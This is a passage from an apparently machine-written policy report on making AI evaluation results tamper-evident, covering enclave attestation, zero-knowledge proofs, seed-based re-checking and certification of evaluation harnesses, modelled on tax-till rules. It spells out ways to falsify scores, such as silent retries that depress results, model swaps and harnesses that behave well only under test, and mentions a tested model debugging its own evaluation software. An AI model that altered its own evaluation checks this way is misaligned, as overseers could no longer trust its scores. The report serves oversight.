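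To replace a transcript in escrow, the developer would need help from both the escrow company and whoever holds the fingerprints. But it could still deposit a useless file from the start. WEB-SRM checks restaurants' data as they arrive, but an escrow company can't check files it can't read. The auditor should therefore have a few randomly chosen deposits opened soon after each run and compare them with their fingerprints.

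Sending readable transcripts straight to the auditor or regulator makes checking easiest. To alter the record unnoticed, the developer would have to persuade every recipient to replace its copy. However, each recipient must protect everything it receives, and a leak at one of them could expose several developers' secrets.

Publishing the fingerprints while keeping the transcripts private gives the strongest protection against rewriting, because nobody can withdraw every public copy. But publication does not preserve the transcripts, and the timing of entries might reveal that a company was preparing a release. The developer could publish one combined fingerprint for all its runs each day, even on days with no runs, so that competitors could not count the runs.

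An authority can use different arrangements for different tests. Transcripts of ordinary coding or mathematics tests could go to the auditor in full, and those containing trade secrets could go into escrow. For biological and cyber tests, the full text could stay on an isolated computer at the developer's site, with an encrypted backup in a secure government facility. After the run had ended, the auditor would use the list of fingerprints to choose which transcripts to read there.

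For all of these tests, the most practical place for the key is probably a module on the developer's site under the auditor's seal. A regulator's server would challenge the module every hour and keep the latest count and fingerprint. Signing could then continue during a short failure of that server. To rewrite a run, the developer would need the auditor's help to get a false signature and somebody at the regulator to replace the stored fingerprint. If the developer also published its daily fingerprint, even those three could not hide the change from anyone who had kept a copy.

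## Proving which model and which code produced the result

A sealed signing module cannot prove that the answers it signs came from the model named in the record. Austria's tax authority identifies each till, a single physical machine, by a registered number. A model is a set of files, and its developer can copy them to thousands of processors, compress them, train them further or run them with new filters, and users may not notice. An auditor therefore needs a definition of "the same model", and then evidence that the named model and the agreed test code produced the score.

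### What counts as the same model

A model's name is weak evidence of which model produced a result. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what an online service might run in place of the model it advertises: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned version (one trained further on new examples) or a quantized version (one that stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory). A service might do this to cut costs or because its servers are busy. Asking the model for its name doesn't settle which model is running. When Cai and colleagues told three other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable.

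A fingerprint of the weights is stronger evidence, but any compression changes it, even if the compression makes no practical difference. In the same study, an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, against 78.2% for the original. The same compression cut the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 20.4% to 15.2%. An auditor should therefore require either a test of the compressed version or evidence comparing it with the original.

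A result also depends on more than the model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which model answered a request, includes the number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule in a model's identity, but leaves external safety filters to a separate identifier. An audit has to cover those filters too. When the UK AI Security Institute could not test the final configuration of GPT-5.5, the open question was about its safeguards, and checking a fingerprint of the weights would not have resolved it.

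| Part of the configuration | Change that users might not notice | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A smaller or fine-tuned model under the same name | Every result |
| Number format | Compression from 16 bits to 4 | Ability, usually slightly but sometimes a lot |
| Hidden prompt and settings | A lower reasoning effort | Scores on difficult tasks |
| Context | Dropping the earlier part of a long conversation | Long tasks |
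| Safeguards | A different filter on questions or answers | Tests of whether users can get dangerous help |

The audit record should identify every part of the tested system, and the result should apply only to that combination of parts. If the developer later changes a filter, earlier tests of the safeguards no longer apply, though tests of what the model can do without safeguards still do. If the weights change, both kinds of test are in doubt. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state such conditions and to expire automatically when the conditions no longer hold, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

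### Evidence from a protected processor

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe three properties of a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys the operator never has, detects tampering with that memory, and can attest to the software inside. Attestation works as follows:

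1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes fingerprints of its firmware and of the software it has loaded.
2. The processor signs these fingerprints with a secret key designed never to leave the chip.
3. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.
4. If they match, the outsider sends data that only this enclave can decrypt.

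Belgium's smart card signs whatever data the till sends it. An enclave can run the whole test itself, so its signature can also cover the software that ran the questions and computed the score.

### A test that keeps both sides' secrets

Developers do not want to hand over their weights, and auditors do not want to hand over test questions that a developer could use for training. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for this situation:

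1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer first compresses it inside another one. That enclave fingerprints both versions and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other.
3. A fresh enclave starts for the audit, creates a pair of keys and attests to its software and its public key.
4. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the code and questions.
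5. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It produces one overall score.
6. The enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the weights, code and questions to the score, sends it to a transparency log and shuts down.
7. When the developer offers the model to users, it loads the weights into another enclave. This enclave compares their fingerprint with the one in the audit statement and stops if they differ. Users receive each answer with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

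The last step would have exposed the mismatch between the tested and released versions of Llama 4 Maverick. Because Meta published the weights, users could have fingerprinted the download and compared it with the audit statement, without needing their own enclave.

The protocol also helps the auditor count runs, because the auditor has to send the questions to every new enclave and so knows how many tests have started. A developer that operates the machine might still block an unwelcome score from leaving it, since Schnabl and colleagues' design does not cover attacks that block traffic. The auditor would then have a run without a result and could demand an explanation, as it would for a run number left open.

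The pseudocode passes the fingerprints of the model and the test to the signing step but does not list the score, although the accompanying text says the signed statement covers it. Anyone who builds the system should check that the score is signed. Only the overall score leaves the enclave, so the design would have to change for an auditor to read the transcripts. The enclave could, for example, encrypt them for the auditor before it shuts down.

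### The cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use GPUs, the processors that normally run large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU questions, documents to summarise, and chat requests that might provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave and on a GPU. The speeds and prices below are based on tokens, which are words or parts of words.

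| Set-up | MMLU accuracy | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 51.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 52.6% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 48.6% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 58.9% | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave does not seem to have caused the lower accuracy, since the two runs on ordinary processors without it scored about the same. The researchers attribute the gap to the compression and to differences in how much text the model could take in. Some answers were also unreadable, and excluding them, accuracy in the enclave was 57.4%.

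At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 matches the $2.61 run without the enclave, and adding the enclave multiplied that price by another 2.2. Most of the extra cost therefore came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. At the measured speeds, a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU, so this version is too slow for long tests of frontier models.

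### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times. By 2026 it was far lower. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same models on the same machine with Nvidia's protection switched on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. The slowdown grows with the traffic between GPUs, which the hardware must encrypt. With badly configured software, the slowdown was 30-40%.

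Other measurements are similar. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Cai and colleagues found that a protected GPU ran 15% slower when handling one request at a time, but less than 3% slower when handling 64 at once. Evaluators can often send many questions at once, so the smaller slowdown should usually apply.

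Support for multiple GPUs matters most for frontier models, which are too large to run on one. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of this support as a limitation. However, Asad and Grunseid measured only GPUs inside a single machine, and a developer that spreads its model over several machines would also need to protect the links between them.

Companies already sell or develop protected services for ordinary use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft Azure that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. Anthropic has published a technical approach to protecting users' prompts in this way, according to the same paper. An authority could adapt a policy like Microsoft's for audits by adding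 the test code and the question set. Brundage and colleagues recommend that leading developers and auditors start by piloting the stronger forms of assurance.

### Weak points of attestation

Researchers have broken several generations of protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that extracted secrets by observing encrypted memory, sent malicious signals to interrupt a protected machine, or misled the processor about where data was stored. Attestation includes the firmware and software versions, so an auditor can reject vulnerable ones after somebody reports a flaw. But the flaw would also cast doubt on older results from the same hardware. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, so their speed measurements don't test whether it is.

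The danger is greater in an audit than in most uses of enclaves, because the company under investigation may operate the machine. The auditor should therefore keep the machine under seal, like the signing module, or use one in a third party's data centre. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on several manufacturers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. However, each additional enclave is another place from which the weights or questions could leak.

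Everyone must still trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. Song adds that the method requires particular GPUs and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer whose public service runs on those chips would have to run its tests on other hardware, and the auditor would have to check that the model behaves the same way on both.

An enclave also covers only what runs inside it. Multiple-choice questions fit easily, but a hacking test needs a simulated network, and many other tests need a second model to grade the answers. If the network or the grading model ran outside the enclave, the developer could alter it without changing the attested fingerprints. Attestation identifies the test code but doesn't show whether it is any good, so somebody has to judge that beforehand.

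### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof could replace trust in the manufacturer with a mathematical check. The developer proves that a secret set of weights produced a given answer to a given question, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying tests as one of the field's three main tasks, alongside training and everyday use.

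*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole benchmarks. The developer runs the benchmark, then publishes a proof for each answer together with a fingerprint of the weights. An outsider checks the proofs and counts the correct answers. A user who later doubts an answer from the public service can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it. The developer can answer users immediately and produce the proofs later, an approach the paper calls "predict, then prove".

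In 2024 these proofs worked only for tiny models. A single proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and each token in an answer needed its own proof. South and colleagues called their system "extremely slow".

Proofs have since become fast enough for models of a useful size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's calculations on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents, or about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens, which is less than the enclave prototype cost in 2025 for a much smaller model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance that a false proof would pass is effectively zero, at around one in 2^103.

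Sable suits models whose weights are already public, because its proofs reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and according to Solberg, it can prove the calculations of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. By default, though, each proof covers only one token, and it does not check whether the developer chose tokens at random as the settings required. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71-93 times as long to prove its calculations as an ordinary system takes to read the same text.

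Both systems produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one the developer normally runs. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, but these proofs need exact whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model first. In one of Solberg's tests, the converted model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the converted versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. In the earlier example, a difference of one or two tasks could put the developer's model on the other side of the 15-task limit. An authority could require tests of both versions and use the higher score.

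### Proving only part of the calculation

A developer can save time by proving only a sample of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the developer divides the calculation into parts and commits to the data passing between them. After that, the verifier chooses which parts the developer must prove. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the developer proved 5 of 163 parts in 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked the proof in 46.3 seconds without the weights.

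If an auditor checked five of the 163 parts at random and the developer had falsified only one, the auditor would have about a 3% chance of catching it. If the developer had falsified half of the parts, for example by using a cheaper model, the auditor would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one.

Song also uses sampling, and allows for rounding so the developer can keep its normal software. With the default settings, a service could get just under half of the calculation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass the check. Lowering the limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a false answer to a multiple-choice question could pass, because changing one letter is enough. These settings protect customers from a service that secretly saves money, but an auditor needs to know that every graded answer is genuine.

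### Re-checking answers with the same random numbers

An auditor with access to the weights can rerun the questions, but the answers may differ even without tampering. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result, and the order depends partly on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though it always had to choose the most likely token.

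According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted a way to prevent this variation. An auditor with the same hardware and software could then expect an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues designed their test for the more common case in which the two systems differ.

When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a score, adds a random number to each and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore repeat the choice. Suppose the model is answering the earlier question about Chloe's boots, and the auditor calculates these totals:

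| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub | 4.1 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| pantry | 4.6 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| garden | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The auditor expects "bathtub". If the transcript has "pantry" instead, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it has "garden", the gap is 2.5, which suggests a different model, different settings or an edited transcript. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares their average with that from honest runs.

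In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit compression from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Smaller changes generally took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues mixed GPU types, the basic test could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness for one model. Re-checking requires no extra computing from the developer, and the auditor can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as a model can write one.

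The developer must not choose the seed, because it could then try a hundred seeds, keep the run with the score it liked best, and still pass every check. The outside register could issue a seed along with each run number. The auditor would also need the weights, probably on a sealed computer at the developer's site.

How much the auditor needs to re-check depends on what the developer might have done. To lower a score from 20 to 15, the developer in the example would have to alter only five of the 100 transcripts. Even an auditor that could recognise any altered transcript would miss all five about 58% of the time if it re-checked ten at random. It would need to re-check 45 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Since reading the answers takes little work, the auditor might as well re-check them all.

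Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster method that compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But a developer could fool it by writing a false answer by hand, running it through the real model and recording the genuine snapshots. The seed-based test is safer for evaluations because it also checks how the model chose the words.

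### Testing the public service from outside

After a release, an auditor may want to know whether customers are getting the model that passed the evaluation. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to check companies that resell access to other companies' models, using only the text of the answers. The auditor repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of answers serves as a statistical fingerprint.

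The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each of five such questions from a trusted source. It then collects 50 answers to each from the service under suspicion and compares the two patterns with a statistical test. Miao and colleagues set the test so that it should wrongly reject an honest service about 5% of the time. They tried it on 16 models, including current ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the cost analysis of four advertised models, the test decided correctly more than 99.5% of the time on average, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

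A regulator could use the model inside the audit enclave as the trusted source. The auditor would collect reference answers there, then buy access to the public service like any other customer and compare its answers. A mismatch would justify asking the developer for an explanation, but it would not prove that the model had been swapped, because a different system prompt or setting can also change the pattern of answers. Nor would a match prove that the weights were identical.

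Small changes to a model are still hard to detect this way. The main benchmark by Miao and colleagues compared different models, not compressed copies of one model. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell original models' writing from that of compressed versions, but the programs' accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Another test could detect compression in some larger models, but it lost almost all its power when the service used the compressed version for only 20% of requests.

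A service might also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the service commit to a record of the model's internal activity before it learns what the auditor will check. Every dishonest strategy the researchers tried either failed the check or took nearly as much computing time as running the advertised model.

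That would discourage a reseller, who cheats to save computing time. But an AI developer trying to avoid a costly safety requirement might willingly pay to run the real model for the auditor and another for everyone else. An audit of the developer can therefore rely less on the cost of cheating and needs evidence about the particular answers that produced the score.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it shows | Errors | Cost |
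|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation in an enclave | Which weights, code and questions produced the score | No known rate; depends on flaws in the hardware | About 1-3% on well-configured GPUs |
| Full mathematical proof | That the committed whole-number version of the model gave the answer | Practically none | 41-50 times the normal running time in Sable |
| Proof of a sample | That the chosen parts of the calculation are correct | Likely to miss small changes | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts |
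| Re-checking with a known seed | That the tokens fit the stated weights and settings | 1% false alarms in the tests; weaker on small changes | Less than running the test again |
| Outside statistical test | That two services behave alike | 5% false alarms by design; can miss compression | Less than 5 cents |

For a test that decides whether a developer may release a model, an authority could combine three of these methods. The developer would run the test in an enclave under the auditor's seal, using a seed from the outside register. The auditor would then confirm that the weights had the same fingerprint and re-check every answer on a separate sealed computer. A flaw in the enclave might let the developer forge the attestation, but the forged answers would still have to pass the re-check. After the release, the auditor could run the outside test every week for a few dollars a year.

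Mathematical proofs are most useful when the weights are public and there is no chip manufacturer or auditor that everyone trusts. For closed models, they may be worth producing for a handful of disputed answers, provided the proof hides the weights and the developer discloses how the whole-number version of the model differs from the one it sells.

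## Approving the evaluation software

Attestation can prove that a particular version of the harness ran, but not that this version records results accurately. Tills have the same problem, since a signing device will sign whatever amount the till program sends it. Several tax authorities therefore regulate the program as well as the signature. They disagree about who should check the program and what should happen when its publisher changes it.

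### Portugal's signed invoices

Portugal put the signature in the invoicing software and required no separate device. *Portaria n.º 363/2010* (Ministério das Finanças e da Administração Pública, 2010), the order on certifying this software, requires a program to export its records in a standard format, make every user log in, and sign each invoice with a private key that only the software's producer knows. The program must have no local or remote function that changes tax data without leaving evidence attached to the original.

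Before selling the program, the producer sends the tax authority a declaration and the matching public key. The authority then has 30 days to issue a certificate. It may test the program first or rely on the producer's declaration alone. The authority can also test the program later, and the finance minister can revoke the certificate. A public list shows which versions are certified.

The signature covers five fields:

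- the invoice date
- the date and time when the program created the record
- the invoice number
- the total including tax
- the signature on the previous invoice in the same series

The program prints four characters of the signature on the invoice, along with the certificate number. An inspector can compare them with the exported file. Restaurant software must also sign the bill a waiter brings before payment. Otherwise a restaurant could show customers an unsigned bill, take their cash and never issue an invoice.

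The signed fields do not include the items sold or the tax rates. Someone could therefore move a sale to a lower tax rate without invalidating the signature, as long as the total stayed the same.

The Autoridade Tributária e Aduaneira's *Ofício Circulado 50001/2013* (2013) allows only the producer to replace the keys, after notifying the tax authority. In principle, this keeps the key from the shopkeeper. But a program that signs invoices offline must store the key on the shop's computer, where a skilled owner might extract it. A dishonest producer could also sign false invoices for a customer. An AI developer usually produces its own harness, so under the Portuguese rule it would hold its own key.

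The scheme has lasted. A 2019 decree-law repealed some of the order's articles, including the one on who had to use certified programs, but left the technical requirements in force.

### Lighter checks in Sweden, the Netherlands and Quebec

According to the OECD, Sweden lists the functions that a till must and must not have, and the manufacturer declares to the tax agency that its model complies. A separate control unit records each sale, so the agency doesn't depend on that declaration alone. Sweden still uses this system.

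The Swedish rules exempt some large companies with good internal controls. A similar exemption for AI evaluations would be a mistake. Most frontier developers could claim to have such controls, but the staff who run them work for the company that benefits from the result.

The Dutch quality mark for tills is voluntary. An independent body sets the standards, checks that manufacturers follow them and polices use of the mark. The tax authority treats a shop with a marked till as a lower risk when it chooses whom to audit. In 2013 the OECD reported that the scheme was operating with the support of many manufacturers, but gave no figures on whether shops with marked tills hid fewer sales.

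A voluntary mark helps honest manufacturers stand out, but a manufacturer that sells suppression tools can choose not to apply for it. Users of marked tills also face a lower risk of audit, so an audit would be less likely to expose a hidden function in one of those tills.

Quebec has relaxed its rules on software changes. For tills connected to the old sealed box, Revenu Québec certified one specific version and a list of features such as refunds, cancellations and training mode. Any change could void the certificate, according to the agency's *Sales Recording Systems Designed to Work With the SRM*. Under the online system, a restaurant may use later versions of a certified product, and the developer needs a new certificate only after certain changes, according to the agency's *Certified Sales Recording Systems That Communicate With the WEB-SRM*. The agency can probably be more flexible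 because it now receives each transaction as it happens. It still warns that certification does not guarantee that a product works.

### France's dispute over self-declaration

Since 2018, French businesses that record customers' payments in till or accounting software have had to use software that keeps the original data unaltered, secure and archived. DGFiP's *TVA* (2016), the tax administration's original guidance, allowed software publishers to show that their product complied by either obtaining a certificate from an accredited company or signing a declaration themselves. A false declaration could bring three years in prison and a fine of EUR 45,000.

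In *Prolifération des logiciels de caisse permissifs auto-attestés* (December 2023), the deputy Christine Pires Beaune asked the government to abolish self-declaration. She argued that tax officials could check only some of the software, and that publishers were competing for dishonest customers by making their programs easier to abuse. The government replied in February 2024 that it had no evidence of more fraud with self-declared software and that outside certification was no guarantee either. It added that about 40 cases had led to almost EUR 1.6 million in fines since the scheme began.

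The French parliament abolished self-declaration by cash-register software publishers from 16 February 2025. Deputies introduced the change by amendment, without prior consultation or a transition period, according to the government's answer to Molac in *Report de la mise en oeuvre de la certification des logiciels de caisse*. Only two companies were accredited to issue certificates. Molac put the price of certification at about EUR 20,000, plus EUR 5,000 to 7,000 a year for renewal, and cited a petition with more than 17,000 signatures. The tax administration gave publishers until 1 September 2026 to comply.

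They never reached that deadline. Parliament adopted the 2026 finance law on 2 February, and its Article 125 restored self-declaration. In *Rétablissement de l'« auto-attestation » pour les logiciels de caisse*, Gonnu (2026) welcomed the result on behalf of April, a free-software association that had campaigned for it. Gonnu also regretted that many free-software businesses had already begun the costly certification process or considered major changes to their business.

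Publishers can therefore choose either route again. Strogach's *French POS Compliance*, a guide from the compliance-software company fiskaly to the rules issued in March 2026, says that a company that builds a till solely for its own shops must still get an outside certificate. The 2016 guidance already contained this restriction. It matters more for AI than the rest of the dispute, because a developer that tests its own model with its own harness is in the same position as that retailer. If a supplier signs a false declaration, its customers might complain or give evidence against it, but a company that builds software only for its own use has no such customers.

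### What the French record can show

Opponents of compulsory certificates cited inspection results. Di Filippo reports in *Fin de l'auto-certification pour les éditeurs de logiciels de caisse* that more than 4,000 checks on till software between 2022 and 2024 led to a penalty for only one publisher, whose product was self-declared. This result is hard to compare with the government's 40 cases, which cover a different period and may include other kinds of offender.

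One case is too few to show which route is safer. The checks may also have been unlikely to find fraud. The procedure in the 2016 guidance lets officials arrive unannounced and ask for the certificate or declaration, but they cannot examine the accounts without opening a separate audit. If most of the 4,000 checks followed this procedure, they mainly showed whether shops had the right document.

Certified software has also been part of a fraud. Di Filippo cites a Paris appeal court ruling of 24 June 2020 as showing that someone could misuse a certified program by altering it during installation or running a second system beside it. By this account, the fraud could begin after certification, even if the certifier had not missed a hidden function. An approved harness would have the same weakness if an engineer could change its settings on the day of a run or use another harness for runs that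 went badly.

### What a harness must do and must never do

Harnesses could have a list similar to the fiscal ones. For example, the French rule on corrections requires a till to correct a payment by adding a plus or minus entry, with the time to the minute, and to keep the original. A harness could correct a mark in almost the same way.

| Function | Rule | How an approver could test it |
|---|---|---|
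| Log every attempt, including repeats after a server error | Required | Cut the connection during a task and look for both attempts |
| Mark aborted runs and keep the finished tasks | Required | Stop a run after 60 tasks |
| Correct a mark by adding an entry | Required | Regrade an answer and look for both marks |
| Label development runs in every file they produce | Required | Try to export the results without the label |
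| Identify the person or AI agent behind each action | Required | Change a setting from two accounts |
| Repeat a task silently | Forbidden | Compare the log with the number of requests the model received |
| Delete or overwrite a sample without trace | Forbidden | Try every editing command and compare the log before and after |
| Switch off logging during a run meant as evidence | Forbidden | Try every setting that affects the log |

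Silent retries deserve particular attention because they can change a score dramatically. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task. If the harness gives it a second attempt after every failure, the expected score rises to

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

A developer that wants its model to look less dangerous could do the reverse. The harness would repeat every success and count it only if the model succeeded again, which would lower the expected score to

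0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

This is far below the 15% threshold in the earlier example, and every answer in the log would be genuine. Retries are still necessary when a server fails, so the harness should log the failed attempt and its error message. An auditor could then see whether "server errors" happened mostly after correct answers.

Testing can show that required functions work, but it cannot rule out forbidden ones. A till with phantomware looks ordinary to a tester who doesn't know how to open the hidden program. A harness could hide a similar function behind an undocumented setting, or behave properly only when it detects the approver's test tasks. The approver therefore has to read the source code. In particular, it should trace every route from the model's answer to the log and the final score, and look for code that skips, repeats or changes a result.

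### Matching the program to its source code

A developer could show the approver honest source code and run something else. Reproducible builds prevent this. A build turns source code and the outside software it depends on into the package that a computer runs, and it is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions gets an identical package:

1. The developer gives the approver the source code, the exact version of every outside component and the build instructions.
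2. The approver builds the package on its own computer.
3. Both sides compute a hash of their package.
4. If the hashes match, the approver signs and publishes the hash. A trusted execution environment can later prove that it loaded that package.

Builds often fail to match at first even when the developer is honest, because the build process may insert the current date, arrange files in a different order or download the newest version of a component. The developer can fix these problems by setting the date and file order in advance and naming exact versions. This takes some work, but it also helps the developer's engineers repeat old tests.

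A matching hash shows only that the package came from the source code. If a shared component contains hidden code, both sides will build it into their packages and the hashes will still match. The approver therefore has to inspect the components that handle answers, marks and logs, or at least confirm that others have.

### Approving a grader

An approver can learn how a simple grader works by reading its source code, for example if it only checks whether an answer matches the word "bathtub". The code reveals much less when the grader is an AI model that marks long answers, because nobody can predict every mark by reading the model's weights. For that kind of grader, the approver can lock the version, prompt and marking instructions, then test it on answers that human experts have already marked.

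Suppose a model solves 18 of the 100 dangerous tasks, but the grader wrongly fails one correct answer in five. The expected score is 14.4, which is below the threshold. If the approver gives this grader 20 correct answers, the chance that it passes them all is 0.8^20, or about 1%, compared with about 33% for five answers. These figures assume that the grader's mistakes are independent. If it fails only answers written in a certain style, the approver needs examples in that style.

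The approver should also include wrong answers in the test set, because a grader can be too lenient as well as too strict. It should keep the test answers secret and replace them regularly, since a developer could otherwise tune the grader to pass.

### When the code changes every week

Evaluation code changes much faster than cash-register software. If a harness changed weekly and every version needed a certificate at the French price, the developer would pay 52 × 20,000 = EUR 1.04 million a year. For a frontier developer, the delay would be a bigger problem than the fee. If certification took the full 30 days of Portugal's limit, the developer would have written four more versions by the time the first certificate arrived.

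Certified till software can also be slow to catch up with its rules. LNE, one of the two French certifiers, issued version 1.4 of its standard in January 2019. According to an LNE certificate for a till program called Domino, LNE did not approve a version that met this standard until May 2020. An audit in March 2021 found a fault, but the previous version's certificate remained valid until the day before the corrected version's certificate began in late October. The certificate does not describe the fault, which may have been minor, but an AI developer could make many release decisions in seven months using an evaluation harness with a known fault.

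France and Quebec limit the delay by approving only important changes. In the French guidance, a new version is "major" if it changes anything that affects the protection of the data, and "minor" otherwise. A certificate can cover later minor versions if the certifier audits the product regularly. A self-declaration can also cover them if the publisher sets aside version numbers for minor changes and promises not to use them for major ones.

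A harness could follow this model if its developer separated a small core from the rest. The core would select the tasks, handle retries, record answers, calculate the score and communicate with the signing module. It should change rarely, and every change would need outside approval. Engineers could update the tools, prompts and simulated networks without approval, because the core would record a fingerprint of each version. Those updates can still affect the score, so the approval would cover only whether the core keeps an accurate record, and the auditor would judge the quality of the test.

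The developer would have an incentive to classify a major change as minor. An automatic check can catch the simplest cases by flagging any change to the core's files. For graders, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same stored answers and ask about every score that differs. An urgent repair could go into use at once, with the results labeled provisional until the approver had examined the repair.

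AI-written code makes this harder, since an AI agent can produce changes faster than an inspector can read them. The approver could use its own AI model, preferably from another company, to look for suspicious changes, but a person should still read every change to the core. Anthropic has already used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. A rule could bar the tested model and its close relatives from changing the core. When a trainee uses a till in training mode, the French guidance requires the record to identify the employee responsible for that trainee. A harness could likewise name the engineer responsible for each of the other AI agents' changes, and the approver could ask that engineer to explain them.

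### Inspect as a common base

If several developers shared the same core, it would need approval only once. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is an obvious candidate because it is open source and already consists of separate components. Auditors would have to learn only one log format, and researchers outside the approving body could look for faults.

Inspect would need changes before it could be approved. Whenever someone excluded a sample or scored it as an empty attempt, the software would have to keep the original result beside the new one and show both in any summary. It would also have to send fingerprints to the outside signer during the run instead of relying on a folder the developer controls.

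Anyone can modify open-source software, so an authority must decide who is responsible for the modified version. French guidance treats the original designer as the publisher if nobody else can change the settings that protect the data. Anyone who does change those settings becomes the publisher. Under this approach, the institute would be responsible for Inspect's unmodified core, and a developer that altered the logging would need approval for its own version. Because the developer would use that version on its own models, the French rule for in-house software would require a certificate from an outside body.

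A common harness could also make dangerous models look safer than they are, because some models do better in their own developer's harness, as GPT-5.2-Codex did. Developers should therefore be able to connect their own tools to the common core. Any fault in that core would affect every company at once. Another body besides the institute should inspect it, since the institute would otherwise be approving its own work.

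### Whether approval is worth the trouble

Approval works best when many users share one program. A certificate for a popular till can cover thousands of shops, and removing a hidden function from the till's software stops the fraud in all of them. Approving a developer's private evaluation harness achieves less because only one company uses it. The case for approval is much stronger when several developers build their harnesses on a shared core, or when the tests decide whether a model is safe to release.

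The cost would burden small evaluation companies more than frontier developers. At French prices, a first certificate might take a large part of the budget for a new test, and two certifiers would have little reason to lower their fees. An authority could pay to have open-source tools approved, which would also address some complaints from French free-software developers.

Certification can also prolong the use of a bad test. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, but a developer that had paid to certify its version might have had a reason to keep using it. Authorities can reduce this risk by approving the recording software separately from the questions and setting an expiry date for every test approval.

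It is harder to keep readers from trusting the approval too much. A reader who sees "approved harness" beside a score may assume that someone has checked the score, when the approver has checked only the program. The certificate should therefore state which version it covers, which functions the approver tested and whether anyone read the source code. Developers with approved harnesses should not get fewer inspections, as shops with the Dutch mark do, until inspections have shown that the records from approved harnesses are reliable.

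For ordinary product benchmarks, a signed declaration and a published fingerprint of the harness are probably enough. For tests used in a release decision, an authority should require an outside certificate for the harness's core, a reproducible build and a tested grader. The developer could declare minor changes itself, but the auditor would need the right to examine any version without notice.

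## Inspecting the records and repeating the tests

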